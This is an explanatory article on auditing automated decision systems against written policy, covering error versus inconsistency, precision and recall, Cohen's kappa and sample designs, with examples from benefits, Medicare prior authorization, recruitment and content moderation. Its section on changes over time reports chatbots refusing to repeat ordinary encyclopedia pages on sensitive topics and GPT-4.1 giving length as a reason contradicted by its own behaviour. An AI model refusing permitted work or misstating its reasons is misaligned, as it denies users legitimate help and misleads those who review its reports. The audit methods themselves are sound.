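# Auditing automated decisions against written policy and using the findings to correct the system

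## What does it mean to audit automated decisions against a written policy?

A decision audit checks decisions an organisation has already made. Auditors draw a sample of past cases, decide each one again under the rules in force at the time of the original decision, and compare their answers with the outcomes. US government agencies have checked samples of their own officials' work since at least the 1970s. The same method applies to software that removes posts from social networks, screens benefit claims or reviews requests for medical treatment.

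A written policy is a text that sets out how to decide a case, such as a statute, an insurer's coverage rule, or a platform's community standards. An automated decision system is software that decides cases under such a text, or prepares decisions that a person usually accepts. It need not contain any AI. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* uses a similar scope for federal departments. It covers software ranging from deterministic, rules-based programs to advanced AI, whether the software assists an officer's judgment or replaces it.

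### Three systems in use

Large platforms receive too many posts for people to read. Small, fast models usually check most of them, and operators reserve large language models for hard cases such as sarcasm and veiled harassment. Large language models can follow written instructions, so an operator can give one the platform's policy and a post, and it can return a judgment and an explanation of why the post breaks the rules. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys this practice.

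Disability benefits adjudicators at the US Social Security Administration (SSA) upload draft decisions to a program named Insight, which provides more than 30 "quality flags" for possible mistakes. A flag may mark a citation to a regulation that does not exist, or a draft that finds a claimant fit for a job despite an impairment that would rule the job out. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) describes Insight in a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures. Insight is at the assisting end of the range because the adjudicator makes the final decision.

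The medical example is newer and involves prior authorization, where a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. In January 2026 Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people, began requiring it for more than a dozen procedures in six states under the WISeR pilot. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the pilot. According to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the first requests came in from 5 January, for services on or after 15 January. Six technology companies handle the requests. They use AI to speed up the check of paperwork against Medicare's rules, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

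The companies can earn a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request, which gives them a motive to refuse. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a licensed clinician must review every refusal, a company earns nothing for a refusal overturned on appeal, and CMS audits the companies' determinations against the existing coverage criteria. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that between January and March CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned.

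Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University found that use of the listed services fell by about 20% in the six states compared with the rest of the country. According to TechTarget, they could not tell whether the missing treatment was wasteful or legitimate. Volume figures cannot show this. A reviewer would have to decide individual requests again under the coverage criteria, and even that would show only whether the refusals met the criteria, not whether the criteria correctly identify wasteful care.

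### Three kinds of fault

People who complain about automated decisions often confuse three different faults, which an example from unemployment benefits can help separate. Suppose a person who quits a job loses the benefit unless they had good cause, and the written policy lists a pay cut of 20% or more as good cause.

- **Error.** The system denies a claimant whose pay fell by 30%. The decision breaks the policy, and an auditor needs only the file and the text to establish it.
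- **Inconsistency.** Two claimants both lost 30% of their pay. The system approves one and denies the other. Nothing relevant separates the two cases, yet the outcomes differ.
- **Bad policy.** The list of good causes leaves out care for a dying parent, and the system denies everyone who quit for that reason. It has applied the policy correctly and evenly, however harsh the result.

A decision audit checks for errors and inconsistencies in decisions. The auditor takes the policy as given, because changing a benefit rule or a coverage criterion is up to a legislature, an agency or a company's management. An auditor who judged decisions against a rule they thought was better would also no longer be measuring compliance.

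Error and inconsistency overlap, but neither implies the other. A system that denied every claimant with a 30% pay cut would be consistent but wrong every time. Decisions can also be inconsistent without being wrong where the policy leaves room for judgment. If the policy referred to a "substantial" pay cut without giving a figure, two officers could reach opposite decisions on a 15% cut and both could defend them.

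Ho and colleagues describe two disability appeals judges in the same hearing office, with the same population of claimants, one of whom granted 89% of claims and the other 19%. Some variation is unavoidable when decisions depend on disputed facts and judges have discretion, but a gap this large suggests that something has gone wrong and is a reason to examine the case files. The percentages alone do not show which judge misapplied the law, or whether both did. ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021) accordingly lists the correct application of law and consistency across cases of the same type as separate things to assess.

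An audit against a written policy can reveal one kind of flaw in the policy itself: unclear rules, which produce errors and inconsistent decisions. At the SSA, reviewers noticed that adjudicators repeatedly made mistakes on certain issues and traced the mistakes to ambiguity in the agency's policy. The agency then issued clarifications. A clear but unjust rule doesn't produce such errors, so the audit wouldn't reveal it.

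### Accuracy, precision and recall

A hypothetical benefits agency has a system that decides 100,000 claims a month. It approves 80,000 and denies 20,000. Of these decisions, 1,600 approvals and 2,000 denials are wrong.

| | Correct under the policy | Wrong under the policy | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approved | 78,400 | 1,600 | 80,000 |
| Denied | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 96,400 | 3,600 | 100,000 |

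Overall accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct:

96,400 ÷ 100,000 = 96.4%

Precision is the share of adverse decisions that were correct. An adverse decision is one that goes against the person affected, which at this agency means a denial:

18,000 ÷ 20,000 = 90%

Recall is the share of cases that called for an adverse decision and received one. The claims that called for a denial are the 18,000 that the system rightly denied and the 1,600 that it wrongly approved, 19,600 in all:

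18,000 ÷ 19,600 ≈ 91.8%

If an agency published only the 96.4% figure, it would be true, but readers could not tell from it that one denial in ten was wrong. The figure is high mainly because most claims are valid and the system approves most of them. A program that approved every claim would score 80.4%, since 80,400 of the 100,000 claimants qualify, and its recall would be zero.

The choice of denominator matters as much as the choice of measure. The same 2,000 people make up 2% of all claimants, about 2.5% of the claimants who qualify, and 10% of those the system denied. All three percentages are correct, but someone who was denied will care most about the last.

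There is also a trade-off between precision and recall. The agency could raise precision by denying only the clearest cases, but it would then pay more claims that the policy excludes. Wrong approvals cost public money, and a wrong denial may leave someone with no income. Neither measure determines how many wrong approvals are acceptable to avoid one wrong denial, so an agency has to decide that separately and should do so openly.

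A real agency knows how many claims it approved and denied, but it doesn't have the rest of this table. An audit uses a sample to estimate how many decisions of each kind were correct.

### How an audit differs from a test before release

Developers test a system before deploying it, often on a gold set (a fixed collection of cases that policy experts have already decided). The test is useful, but a good score does not establish that the system will decide live cases equally well.

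One reason is the mix of cases. Suppose the invented agency's developers had tested the system on 1,000 claims, half of them valid and half invalid, to have plenty of both. Suppose the system also made mistakes at the same rates as in live use, wrongly denying about 2.5% of valid claims and correctly denying about 91.8% of invalid ones. It would deny about 12 valid claims and 459 invalid ones, so its precision would be about 97%. In live use, where four claims in five are valid, precision is 90%. Wrong denials make up a larger share of all denials in live use because a larger share of claims are valid.

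A live decision may also depend on things outside the model, such as a scanned form, a database lookup, a prompt that someone edited last week and a clerk who clicks "accept". A test of the model alone leaves these out, whereas an audit starts from the outcome the claimant received.

Conditions also change after release. Kath and colleagues warn that moderation systems can silently become biased or outdated as language and social norms shift, and a new statute or coverage rule can have the same effect immediately. Earlier measurements are then out of date even if the software has not changed. Kath and colleagues therefore treat auditing as a continuing stage in a moderation system's life.

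Unlike test sets, live cases have no marked right answers, so auditors have to work them out. This takes expert time and raises the question of who has the authority to say what was correct. But the cases belong to real people, and an agency that finds a wrong denial can still correct it.

### Origins in the review of human adjudicators

Most of these ideas predate the software. In June 1973, ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* urged federal agencies to immediately start work on "statistical quality assurance reporting systems". Its reasons would also apply to many automated systems today. Programmes handled very large numbers of claims, individual determinations could be difficult, and claimants often lacked the means to prepare a claim well or appeal a denial.

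ACUS described three connected operations: setting standards and methods for measuring accuracy, timeliness and fairness; applying them continuously to the agency's decisions; and using the results to identify needed improvements. It also wanted reports detailed enough to act on, which a single accuracy rate would not have been. The reports were to distinguish types of case and stages of the process, and to allow separate evaluation of the substance of a decision, how the agency gathered evidence and whether it followed procedure.

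Mashaw's 1973 report, *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits*, reviewed programmes including social security disability benefits, veterans' pensions and compensation for injured longshoremen. Ho and colleagues recount that he saw an advantage in sampling cases besides its lower cost, because an agency that rechecks every case corrects errors one by one and has less reason to look for their common cause.

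In 2021, ACUS distinguished quality assurance from appeals more firmly than it had before. It said that the purpose of quality assurance includes finding systemic problems and is not primarily to correct individual cases. In *Comment from Senior Fellow Jerry L. Mashaw on Quality Assurance Systems*, Mashaw (2021) pointed out that state examiners make most SSA decisions, and that quality assurance is the only check on cases nobody appeals, "all grants and most denials". The invented agency's 1,600 wrong approvals would be among those cases, since claimants who have been paid have no reason to appeal.

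Some of the older practice of auditing human decisions does not transfer to software. Many US adjudicators have a legally protected measure of independence, so a reviewer can advise them but cannot directly change how they reason. By the early 2000s the SSA had learned that its judges' decisions came back for reconsideration for much the same reasons each year, and that the judges' behaviour hardly changed. Software has no such independence, so an engineer who edits a prompt or a line of code can change every later decision of that kind in an afternoon, and can introduce a new error across all of them just as fast.

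### The audit cycle

The three operations of 1973 expand into six steps: sample, decide again, compare, find the cause, correct, and check again.

At the invented agency, staff would first draw a sample from the month's 100,000 decisions, including both approvals and denials. Policy experts would then decide each sampled claim from scratch. The audit treats their answer, called the reference decision, as correct. Staff would compare the system's decisions with the reference decisions to estimate accuracy, precision and recall. About one in ten of the sampled denials should turn out to be wrong.

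The agency cannot tell from that figure what to change. Perhaps the system misreads payslips from people with weekly wages, or the prompt paraphrases the good-cause rule and drops an exception, or the policy contradicts itself and the experts disagree as well. Each cause needs a different repair (to the code, the prompt or the policy text), and retraining the model would be a poor answer to any of them. To diagnose errors, the SSA's internal appeals body mapped the issues that arise in 2,000 types of decision and, as Ho and colleagues describe, classified the reasons for sending cases back as 156 specific errors under ten headings, each with a numeric code so that staff would record the same mistake in the same way.

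To correct the system, the agency must prevent the next wrong denial and decide what to do for the people it has already denied. It must then draw new cases and measure again, because a plausible repair may not work.

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals shows why the last step matters. Under its Quality Review programme, experienced attorneys checked a random selection of draft decisions and corrected legal errors before the decisions went out. The Board's stated aim was to reduce appeals and the number of cases that courts sent back. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, used data on more than 500,000 of the Board's cases to compare reviewed and unreviewed cases, and found that the reviewed ones fared no better.

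## How is inconsistency measured?

Auditors measure inconsistency by comparing a system's decisions with each other. This shows whether the same claim would get the same answer tomorrow, and whether two claimants in the same position get the same treatment. Comparing the system's decisions with reference decisions shows how often the system was wrong, but it does not show either of these things. Comparisons between the system's own decisions also cost less because they need no reference decisions, but they cannot detect a mistake that the system makes every time.

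### Disagreement with the reference decision

Auditors need to count wrongful adverse decisions and wrongful favourable ones separately. The invented agency's system wrongly denies 2,000 claims a month and wrongly approves 1,600. If an edited prompt cut the wrong denials to 1,000 but raised the wrong approvals to 2,600, the total would still be 3,600, and a report that gave only the total would show no change.

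*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem with real posts. The study tested whether vision-language models, which take in text and images, could apply the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. The researchers collected 4,000 posts in four sets of 1,000: a random sample, posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, unlabelled posts that resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations. Two of them independently judged every post under Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled the remaining disagreements.

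Some prompts gave the models written instructions, consisting of the label definitions, Bluesky's community guidelines and detailed rules for applying the labels. The other prompts gave them the definitions and ten typical past decisions for each label. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet, draft the detailed rules, mostly from the documentation of an image classifier that Bluesky uses.

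These results are for the random posts; the annotators judged 2.7% of them harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bluesky's own service | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5, instructions | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5, examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4, instructions | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
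| Gemma 4, examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6, instructions | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6, examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Bluesky's service flagged no harmless posts in this set but missed most of the harmful ones. The set held only 27 harmful posts, so each one changes recall by almost four percentage points. GPT-5.6 had nearly the same F1 with and without examples. With examples, it caught far more harmful posts, but a larger share of the posts it flagged were harmless.

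At their best, instructions and examples worked about equally well, but examples roughly tripled the cost of using the commercial models, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, and made Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower. Across ten models, the false-positive rate on the random posts was 13.6% with typical examples and 28.7% with the past posts most similar to the one under review. Using past decisions as examples can also pass old mistakes to a new model. Annotators judged that about 16% of the posts Bluesky had labelled were harmless.

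### The repeat disagreement rate

The simplest test of consistency is to give the system the same case twice. Language models often generate text partly at random, so the same case can get different decisions. The repeat disagreement rate is the share of cases in which the two decisions differ.

In early 2026, the campaign group Privacy International ran a test of this kind on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Its *Technical Annex* (2026) describes the design. For each of two roles, legal officer and technologist, staff created ten identical listings and sent the same CV to all ten. They also sent each CV ten times to a single listing.

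That July, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reported that the same CV could receive different scores from the same tool. Talenteria scored one legal officer CV from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and one technologist CV from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal was more consistent on the technologist's own CV, with eight of ten scores at 28%, but it gave a version written by ChatGPT both 55% and 78%. In Talenteria's AI-conducted video interviews, the legal officer candidate's scripted answers scored from 4.9 to 6.0.

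Variation in a score matters most when it changes the decision. The researchers later told Talenteria to reject anyone scoring below 6. At that threshold, every technologist application should be rejected, however much the scores vary, while the legal officer could be rejected or interviewed on the same CV. The platform also did not apply the threshold reliably, a fault that testing the scoring model alone would have missed. It rejected two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but did not reject others with the same score.

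The researchers used free trials, and Talenteria says it has since changed its models and scoring. Nobody independently assessed what score the CVs deserved, so the test is evidence of inconsistency but not of error.

### Correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa

Suppose the invented agency takes 100 claims from people who quit their jobs and runs each one through its system twice.

| | Denied in second run | Approved in second run | Total |
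|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Denied in first run | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Approved in first run | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two runs agree on 90 of the 100 claims, so the repeat disagreement rate is 10%. The rate is higher among the 20 people denied in the first run, five of whom would have been approved in the second.

Raw agreement flatters the system because most claims end in approval. Imagine a program that ignored the files and denied 20% of claims at random. Two runs would both deny 4% of claims (0.20 × 0.20) and both approve 64% (0.80 × 0.80), so they would agree on 68% without reading anything. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this chance agreement, as a share of the most it could exceed it by:

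kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.22 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Raw agreement overstates consistency more as one outcome becomes more common. Suppose an agency denied only six of 100 claims in each run, with the same ten disagreements. One claim would be denied in both runs and 89 approved in both. Raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would be about 88.7% and kappa about 0.11. Because kappa depends on the mix of outcomes as well as on the system's reliability, an agency should publish the full table alongside kappa.

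In the Bluesky study, 95% to 96% of two models' decisions to flag or not flag the random posts stayed the same regardless of how much of the policy the prompt contained. Nearly all those posts were harmless, so the figure would probably have been high even if decisions on the difficult ones changed often. Majumdar and colleagues attribute the high agreement between different models on these posts largely to the number of safe posts. They set the open models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, and did not report how often a model changed its answer when given the same prompt again.

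Repeat runs also give a minimum error rate. If every claim has one right answer, one of the two decisions in each split case must be wrong. At least 10 of the agency's 200 decisions (5%) were therefore wrong, and the agency can work this out without asking an expert to decide any claims. This is higher than the 3.6% error rate for the month's whole caseload, which is plausible for claims that depend on the good-cause rule.

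### Pairs of like cases

An agency can bring the repeat disagreement rate close to zero by switching off the system's randomness or storing its first answer, but two claimants who each lost 30% of their pay might still get different decisions. To find such cases, auditors pair different claims that match on everything the policy makes relevant, and count the pairs with different outcomes. This test can detect unequal treatment of real people, but it can mislead if the paired claims differ in a relevant fact that the auditors left out.

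For the third set of Bluesky posts, the researchers used software to search 40 million posts for the unlabelled post closest in content to each one that Bluesky had labelled. Annotators judged 34.6% of these matches harmful, which means Bluesky had labelled one post and left a similar, harmful one unlabelled. But most of the matches did not break the policy, so an auditor who treated every pair as alike would have found inconsistency where Bluesky had good reason to treat the posts differently. Someone still has to check the pairs against the policy after software suggests them.

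### Pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail

Auditors can also make their own pairs by copying a claim, changing a detail that is irrelevant under the policy, such as the claimant's name or the order of the documents, and running both versions through the system. If the answers differ more often than they do for two identical copies, the detail is affecting decisions. This identifies a cause, which matching real cases rarely does, but it covers only the details that auditors think to change.

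Language is one such detail. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked chatbots to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages and counted the refusals. They gave DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, each page in English and in Chinese translation. It refused 2.5% of the English pages and 2.7% of the Chinese ones. In either language, it refused about 31% of the pages on politically sensitive Chinese topics.

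The totals were similar, but refusals differed by topic. Within the sensitive category, English prompts drew more refusals on free speech and liberalism, while Chinese prompts drew more on the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule. Auditors therefore have to compare the pairs one by one. Translation can change a text's meaning, so some of the differences may be legitimate.

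The recruitment test also compared each candidate's CV with a version that ChatGPT had rewritten using the job advertisement. Both platforms tended to score the rewritten CV higher, even though it had placeholder text where the degree should have been. The rewriting changed too many things for the test to isolate one cause, but Privacy International suggests keyword matching as a possible explanation.

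### Changes between versions and over time

A new model or an edited prompt can change decisions even if the policy stays the same. To detect this, auditors run a fixed set of cases through the old and new versions, or through the same service at regular intervals.

Dai and colleagues measured inconsistency by asking chatbots to repeat the same Wikipedia pages every two weeks in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of pages, and its newer GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The researchers also counted the pages that a model repeated in some rounds and refused in others, and found 173 for GPT-4.1 (5.55%), 62 for GPT-5 (1.99%) and only 7 for DeepSeek in English (0.22%). DeepSeek refused about twice as many pages as GPT-5, but it was far more consistent about which ones it refused.

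Some changes were abrupt. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September. Each topic had about ten pages, so four extra refusals would account for the rise. Some of those refusals could have been random, because each round had only one run.

The researchers dealt with this problem directly when GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion also rose. They ran four pages another 100 times each:

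- **"History of abortion"**, which the model regularly refused, drew 100 refusals.
- **"Abortion"**, which it had only recently begun to refuse, drew 88 outright refusals and 12 evasive answers.
- **"Anti-abortion movements"**, which it had not previously refused, drew 75 refusals.
- **"Skilled worker"**, an unrelated page for comparison, drew none.

The regular rounds had therefore missed a page that the model refused three times in four. Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased. The evidence supports that conclusion but not a much stronger one, because they had no matching set of 100 runs from before the rise. An agency can avoid this gap by running its fixed cases many times both before and after a change.

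Comparing versions does not show which one is right. GPT-5's lower refusal rate is an improvement only if the refusals were mistakes. The study measured whether chatbots would repeat encyclopedia text, which is a different task from ruling on users' posts.

### The same outcome under different rules

Suppose the agency's system denies two claimants with identical facts, one for quitting without good cause and the other for filing late. Every measure described so far would count the two decisions as consistent. But the claimants would need different evidence for an appeal, and at least one of the reasons is probably wrong.

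To compare the models' reasons, Majumdar and colleagues had them quote the parts of the policy that supported their decisions on posts Bluesky had labelled. Two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, each left about half of the policy's 177 rules uncited, and neither cited 40.1% of them. How often the two models cited each rule was more similar when they chose the same label (a rank correlation of 0.82) than when they chose different labels (0.58). A correlation of 1 would mean that the rules had the same order from most cited to least for both models.

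The citations help locate the disagreement. When Gemma 4 labelled a post rude and Qwen 3.5 labelled it safe, Gemma 4 more often quoted the definition of rudeness and Qwen 3.5 more often quoted the exceptions to it. Policy writers could clarify when an exception applies.

These correlations compare totals over many posts, so they don't show whether the models cited the same rule for the same post. A quoted rule may also have had little to do with the decision. For example, GPT-4.1 gave length as its reason for not repeating a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, but Dai and colleagues found more than 380 cases in which it had repeated a longer page.

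### Consistency is not correctness

The remedy for a faulty system depends on whether it lacks consistency, correctness or both. The table uses the agency's 20% good-cause rule, except in the lower left cell, which assumes a vaguer rule that refers only to a "substantial" cut.

| | Decisions the policy allows | Decisions that break the policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | The system approves everyone with a 30% cut. | The system denies everyone with a 30% cut. |
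| **Erratic** | The system approves some people with a 15% cut and denies others, and the vague rule permits both. | The system approves some people with a 30% cut and denies others. |

Running a case several times and taking the majority answer can make an erratic system more accurate. If the system approves a valid claim in 80% of runs, the majority answer from three independent runs would be approval about 90% of the time. Repetition doesn't help when the system always denies the claim, so the agency has to find the faulty instruction or line of code and reopen every case it affected.

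Steady errors of this kind also occur in content moderation. Kath and colleagues cite research on older language models in which some, such as Flan-T5, regularly labelled too little content as abusive, while others, such as GPT-3.5, labelled too much. Each model's bias stayed in the same direction across datasets and prompts, so only a comparison with reference decisions could have exposed it, not repeating the test.

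### When the policy leaves discretion

Some variation may be legitimate. In its reply to Privacy International, Talenteria (2026) argued that recruitment is not purely mechanical and that qualified people sometimes weigh the same CV differently. This is a fair point about policies that call for judgment, such as a rule that refers only to a "substantial" pay cut.

In the Bluesky study, the two annotators agreed well when they first labelled the posts, with a kappa of 0.813. Two authors then independently reviewed posts on which Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 had disagreed, and judged whether one model, both or neither had made the better decision. Their kappa was only 0.27. This figure comes from a selection of hard cases, and the annotators were researchers rather than professional moderators, so it does not measure the usual level of agreement in moderation. It does suggest that the policy left many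 of these cases open to judgment.

Discretion is a weak defence for a system that gives different answers to the same file. A recruiter who reads a CV generously can explain why and read the next one the same way. When software scores the same CV at 5.5 and then at 7.23, no change in the candidate can justify the difference.

Auditors can also measure discretion by having several experts decide the same cases independently, as in the "noise audits" that researchers use to study human judges. Where the experts agree, the policy probably settles the case, and an erratic answer from the system is a fault. Suppose the agency's experts agree on six of its ten split claims and disagree on the other four. The minimum number of errors then falls from ten to six, and the other four claims go to the people who write the policy.

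Those people can narrow the discretion by setting a figure for "substantial" or listing the factors that count. The Bluesky annotators similarly wrote explicit rules for borderline cases, such as artistic nudity and figurative threats, after a trial on 100 posts. Most of their later disagreements concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats, which suggests that a platform should set a separate limit on variation for each rule. Talenteria says it also tries to limit variation, through clearer scoring criteria and review by recruiters.

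## Which decisions should be sampled, and how many?

Deciding a claim again takes an expert's time, so the hypothetical agency can check only a few hundred of its 100,000 monthly decisions. To estimate an error rate, it needs a probability sample, in which every decision had a known, nonzero chance of selection. These chances can differ, so the agency can sample more heavily where it expects mistakes.

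### Complaints, convenient files and low-confidence cases

An agency should investigate complaints, but it cannot calculate its error rate from them. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 people denied in a month complain, and experts find that 400 of them qualified. That 40% error rate applies only to the people who complained. The rate for all the month's denials could be anywhere from 2%, if every other denial was right, to 97%, if every other denial was wrong.

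Reports from users of social networks have similar gaps. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, point out that users under-report many harms, that some people don't report prohibited content they went looking for, and that rare violations produce too few reports to track. At Pinterest, where they work, the amount of prohibited content that users saw correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

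Choosing files for convenience causes the same problem, but it is harder to notice. An auditor who takes the first 200 files that open on screen leaves out claims with paper attachments, where the software may make most of its mistakes.

Some auditors check the cases in which the system reported the least confidence. This finds errors but misses those the system made with high confidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. On a test that combined text and images, all eight models were overconfident on average, by 10.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 59.6 points for the worst model.

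Auditors can calculate how far the error rate in a random sample is likely to be from the error rate across all decisions. They can't do this for complaints, because nobody knows how likely each claimant is to complain. A random sample still leaves most decisions unchecked, and the unchecked ones could in principle all be wrong.

### Simple random sampling

In a simple random sample, every decision has the same chance of selection. If the agency draws 400 of its 100,000 decisions, it can expect about 320 approvals and 80 denials, and about eight of the denials will be wrong. Eight out of 80 is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 19%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. The agency could not tell from this sample whether about one in 20 of its denials was wrong or nearly one in five.

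The usual formula for the number of cases needed is:

cases needed ≈ 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin²

For an error rate near 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points either way, this gives 384 denials. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that US federal guidelines from 2018 specified that margin, at 95% confidence, for estimates of improper payments. Later guidelines gave programmes more discretion.

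Halving the margin of error quadruples the sample, from 384 denials to about 1,540. The size of the caseload hardly matters. A sample of 400 decisions gives almost the same precision whether it is drawn from 100,000 decisions or a million. Only one decision in five is a denial, so the agency would have to check about 1,900 randomly chosen decisions to collect 384 denials.

### Stratified sampling

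The agency knows which decisions were denials before it draws the sample, so it can divide the month's decisions into groups, called strata, and sample each one separately. If it sampled 200 approvals and 200 denials, it would find about 20 wrong denials, and the interval would narrow to roughly 7% to 15%. The experts would still review 400 cases.

The agency cannot then add the two halves together. It would find about four wrong approvals as well as the 20 wrong denials, and 24 errors in 400 decisions is 6%, well above the true overall rate of 3.6%. Denials make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the caseload, so each group's rate must count according to its share of the caseload:

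(0.80 × 2%) + (0.20 × 10%) = 3.6%

The best way to divide the checks depends on what the agency wants to know. Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the overall error rate by making each group's number of checks proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its errors. Here it would mean checking about 260 approvals and 140 denials. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, would be 0.86 percentage points, compared with 0.90 for an even split. An agency that cares most about wrong denials could therefore check 200 of each and lose little precision in the overall estimate.

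Splitting checks evenly among groups can make an audit's estimate less accurate when the groups differ greatly in size. Choi and colleagues took 8,000 questions with known answers, grouped GPT-5.5's answers by stated confidence, and repeatedly simulated an audit of 200 of them. The typical error in estimating the model's accuracy was 4.56 points with an even split and 2.46 points when each group got checks in proportion to its size. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points. The even split put too many checks on small groups and too few on the groups that held most of the answers.

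Neyman allocation also requires the error rate in each group, which the audit is meant to estimate. For this reason, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) use proportional allocation to monitor deployed models in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. An agency that audits every month can use last month's rates as a guide.

Small groups of claimants may need their own strata. If 2% of claims come from people who applied in a minority language, a simple random sample of 400 would contain about eight such claims, too few to judge how the system treats that group.

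### Risk-weighted sampling

Suppose the agency also has a risk score that predicts which denials are likely to be wrong. The score marks 2,000 of the 20,000 denials, and half of those are wrong. Of the other 18,000, about 5.6% are wrong, so each group contains 1,000 wrong denials. The agency can check 200 denials in all and has to decide how many to take from each group.

| Marked denials checked | Other denials checked | Wrong denials found | Raw share wrong | Standard error after reweighting |
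|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 180 | 20 | 10% | 1.9 points |
| 40 | 160 | 29 | 14% | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 100 | 56 | 28% | 2.1 points |
| 180 | 20 | 91 | 46% | 4.6 points |

With 100 from each group, the experts find about 56 wrong denials. A simple random sample of 200 denials would find about 20. The raw share of 28% is misleading, because the agency deliberately looked where errors were common. Marked denials are a tenth of all denials, and reweighting restores the true rate:

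(0.10 × 50%) + (0.90 × 5.6%) ≈ 10%

The standard error is about 2.1 points, the same as for the simple random sample of 200, so the agency's estimate of the error rate is no more precise. But the agency has found 36 more mistakes whose causes it can trace.

In the last row, the agency relies too heavily on the score. It finds even more errors, but it checks only 20 of the 18,000 unmarked denials. Each of those 20 represents 900 people, so one more error among them would raise the estimated error rate by 4.5 points.

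### Weighting by the chance of selection

The same correction works when every decision has a different chance of selection. Auditors weight each checked decision by the inverse of its chance:

estimated error rate = Σ(yᵢ ÷ πᵢ) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ πᵢ)

πᵢ is the chance that decision *i* entered the sample, and yᵢ is 1 if the decision was wrong and 0 if it was right. Both sums run over the sampled decisions. When the agency checks 100 of its 2,000 marked denials, each has a 5% chance of selection and so counts as 20. Each of the 100 sampled unmarked denials counts as 180. The 50 errors found among the marked denials represent 1,000 wrong denials, and the five or six found among the unmarked denials represent about 1,000 more.

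A poor risk score doesn't bias the result, because the weights depend only on each decision's chance of selection, which the agency set. But every decision must have some chance of being selected. If the agency never checked unmarked denials, no weighting could account for the 1,000 mistakes among them.

Unequal weights usually reduce precision, and auditors express the loss as an effective sample size. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) defines this as the number of uniformly drawn cases that would give the same accuracy. The sample of 180 marked and 20 other denials has an effective size of only about 42. The even split has an effective size of 200, and the sample of 40 and 160 has one of about 274.

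A common shortcut, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, needs only the weights:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The shortcut gives 122 for the even split and 25 for the most lopsided one. It is too pessimistic here because it doesn't account for the benefit of separating denials with different error rates. It is still useful for spotting when a few heavily weighted cases may dominate an estimate.

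### When the risk score is poor

An inaccurate score can make weighted sampling less precise than a simple random draw. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), by Zrnic and Candès, proposed concentrating human labels on cases where a model is uncertain and using the model's predictions elsewhere, with weights to keep the estimate unbiased. Li and colleagues later tested this on a post-election survey, using a model they had trained on little data. Its uncertainty scores were so poor that the method had a smaller effective sample size than uniform sampling. They propose mixing the two methods, moving closer to uniform sampling when the scores seem unreliable.

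Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combined risk weights with strata and tested the result on six datasets. On breast cancer data with 50 labels, risk weights alone were 0.92 times as efficient as random sampling, while the combination was 1.65 times as efficient. On images of handwritten digits with 80 labels, risk weights alone were 3.44 times as efficient as random sampling, and the combination was 2.20 times as efficient. No design was best on every dataset, so an agency has reason to run a small trial before committing a year's audits to one.

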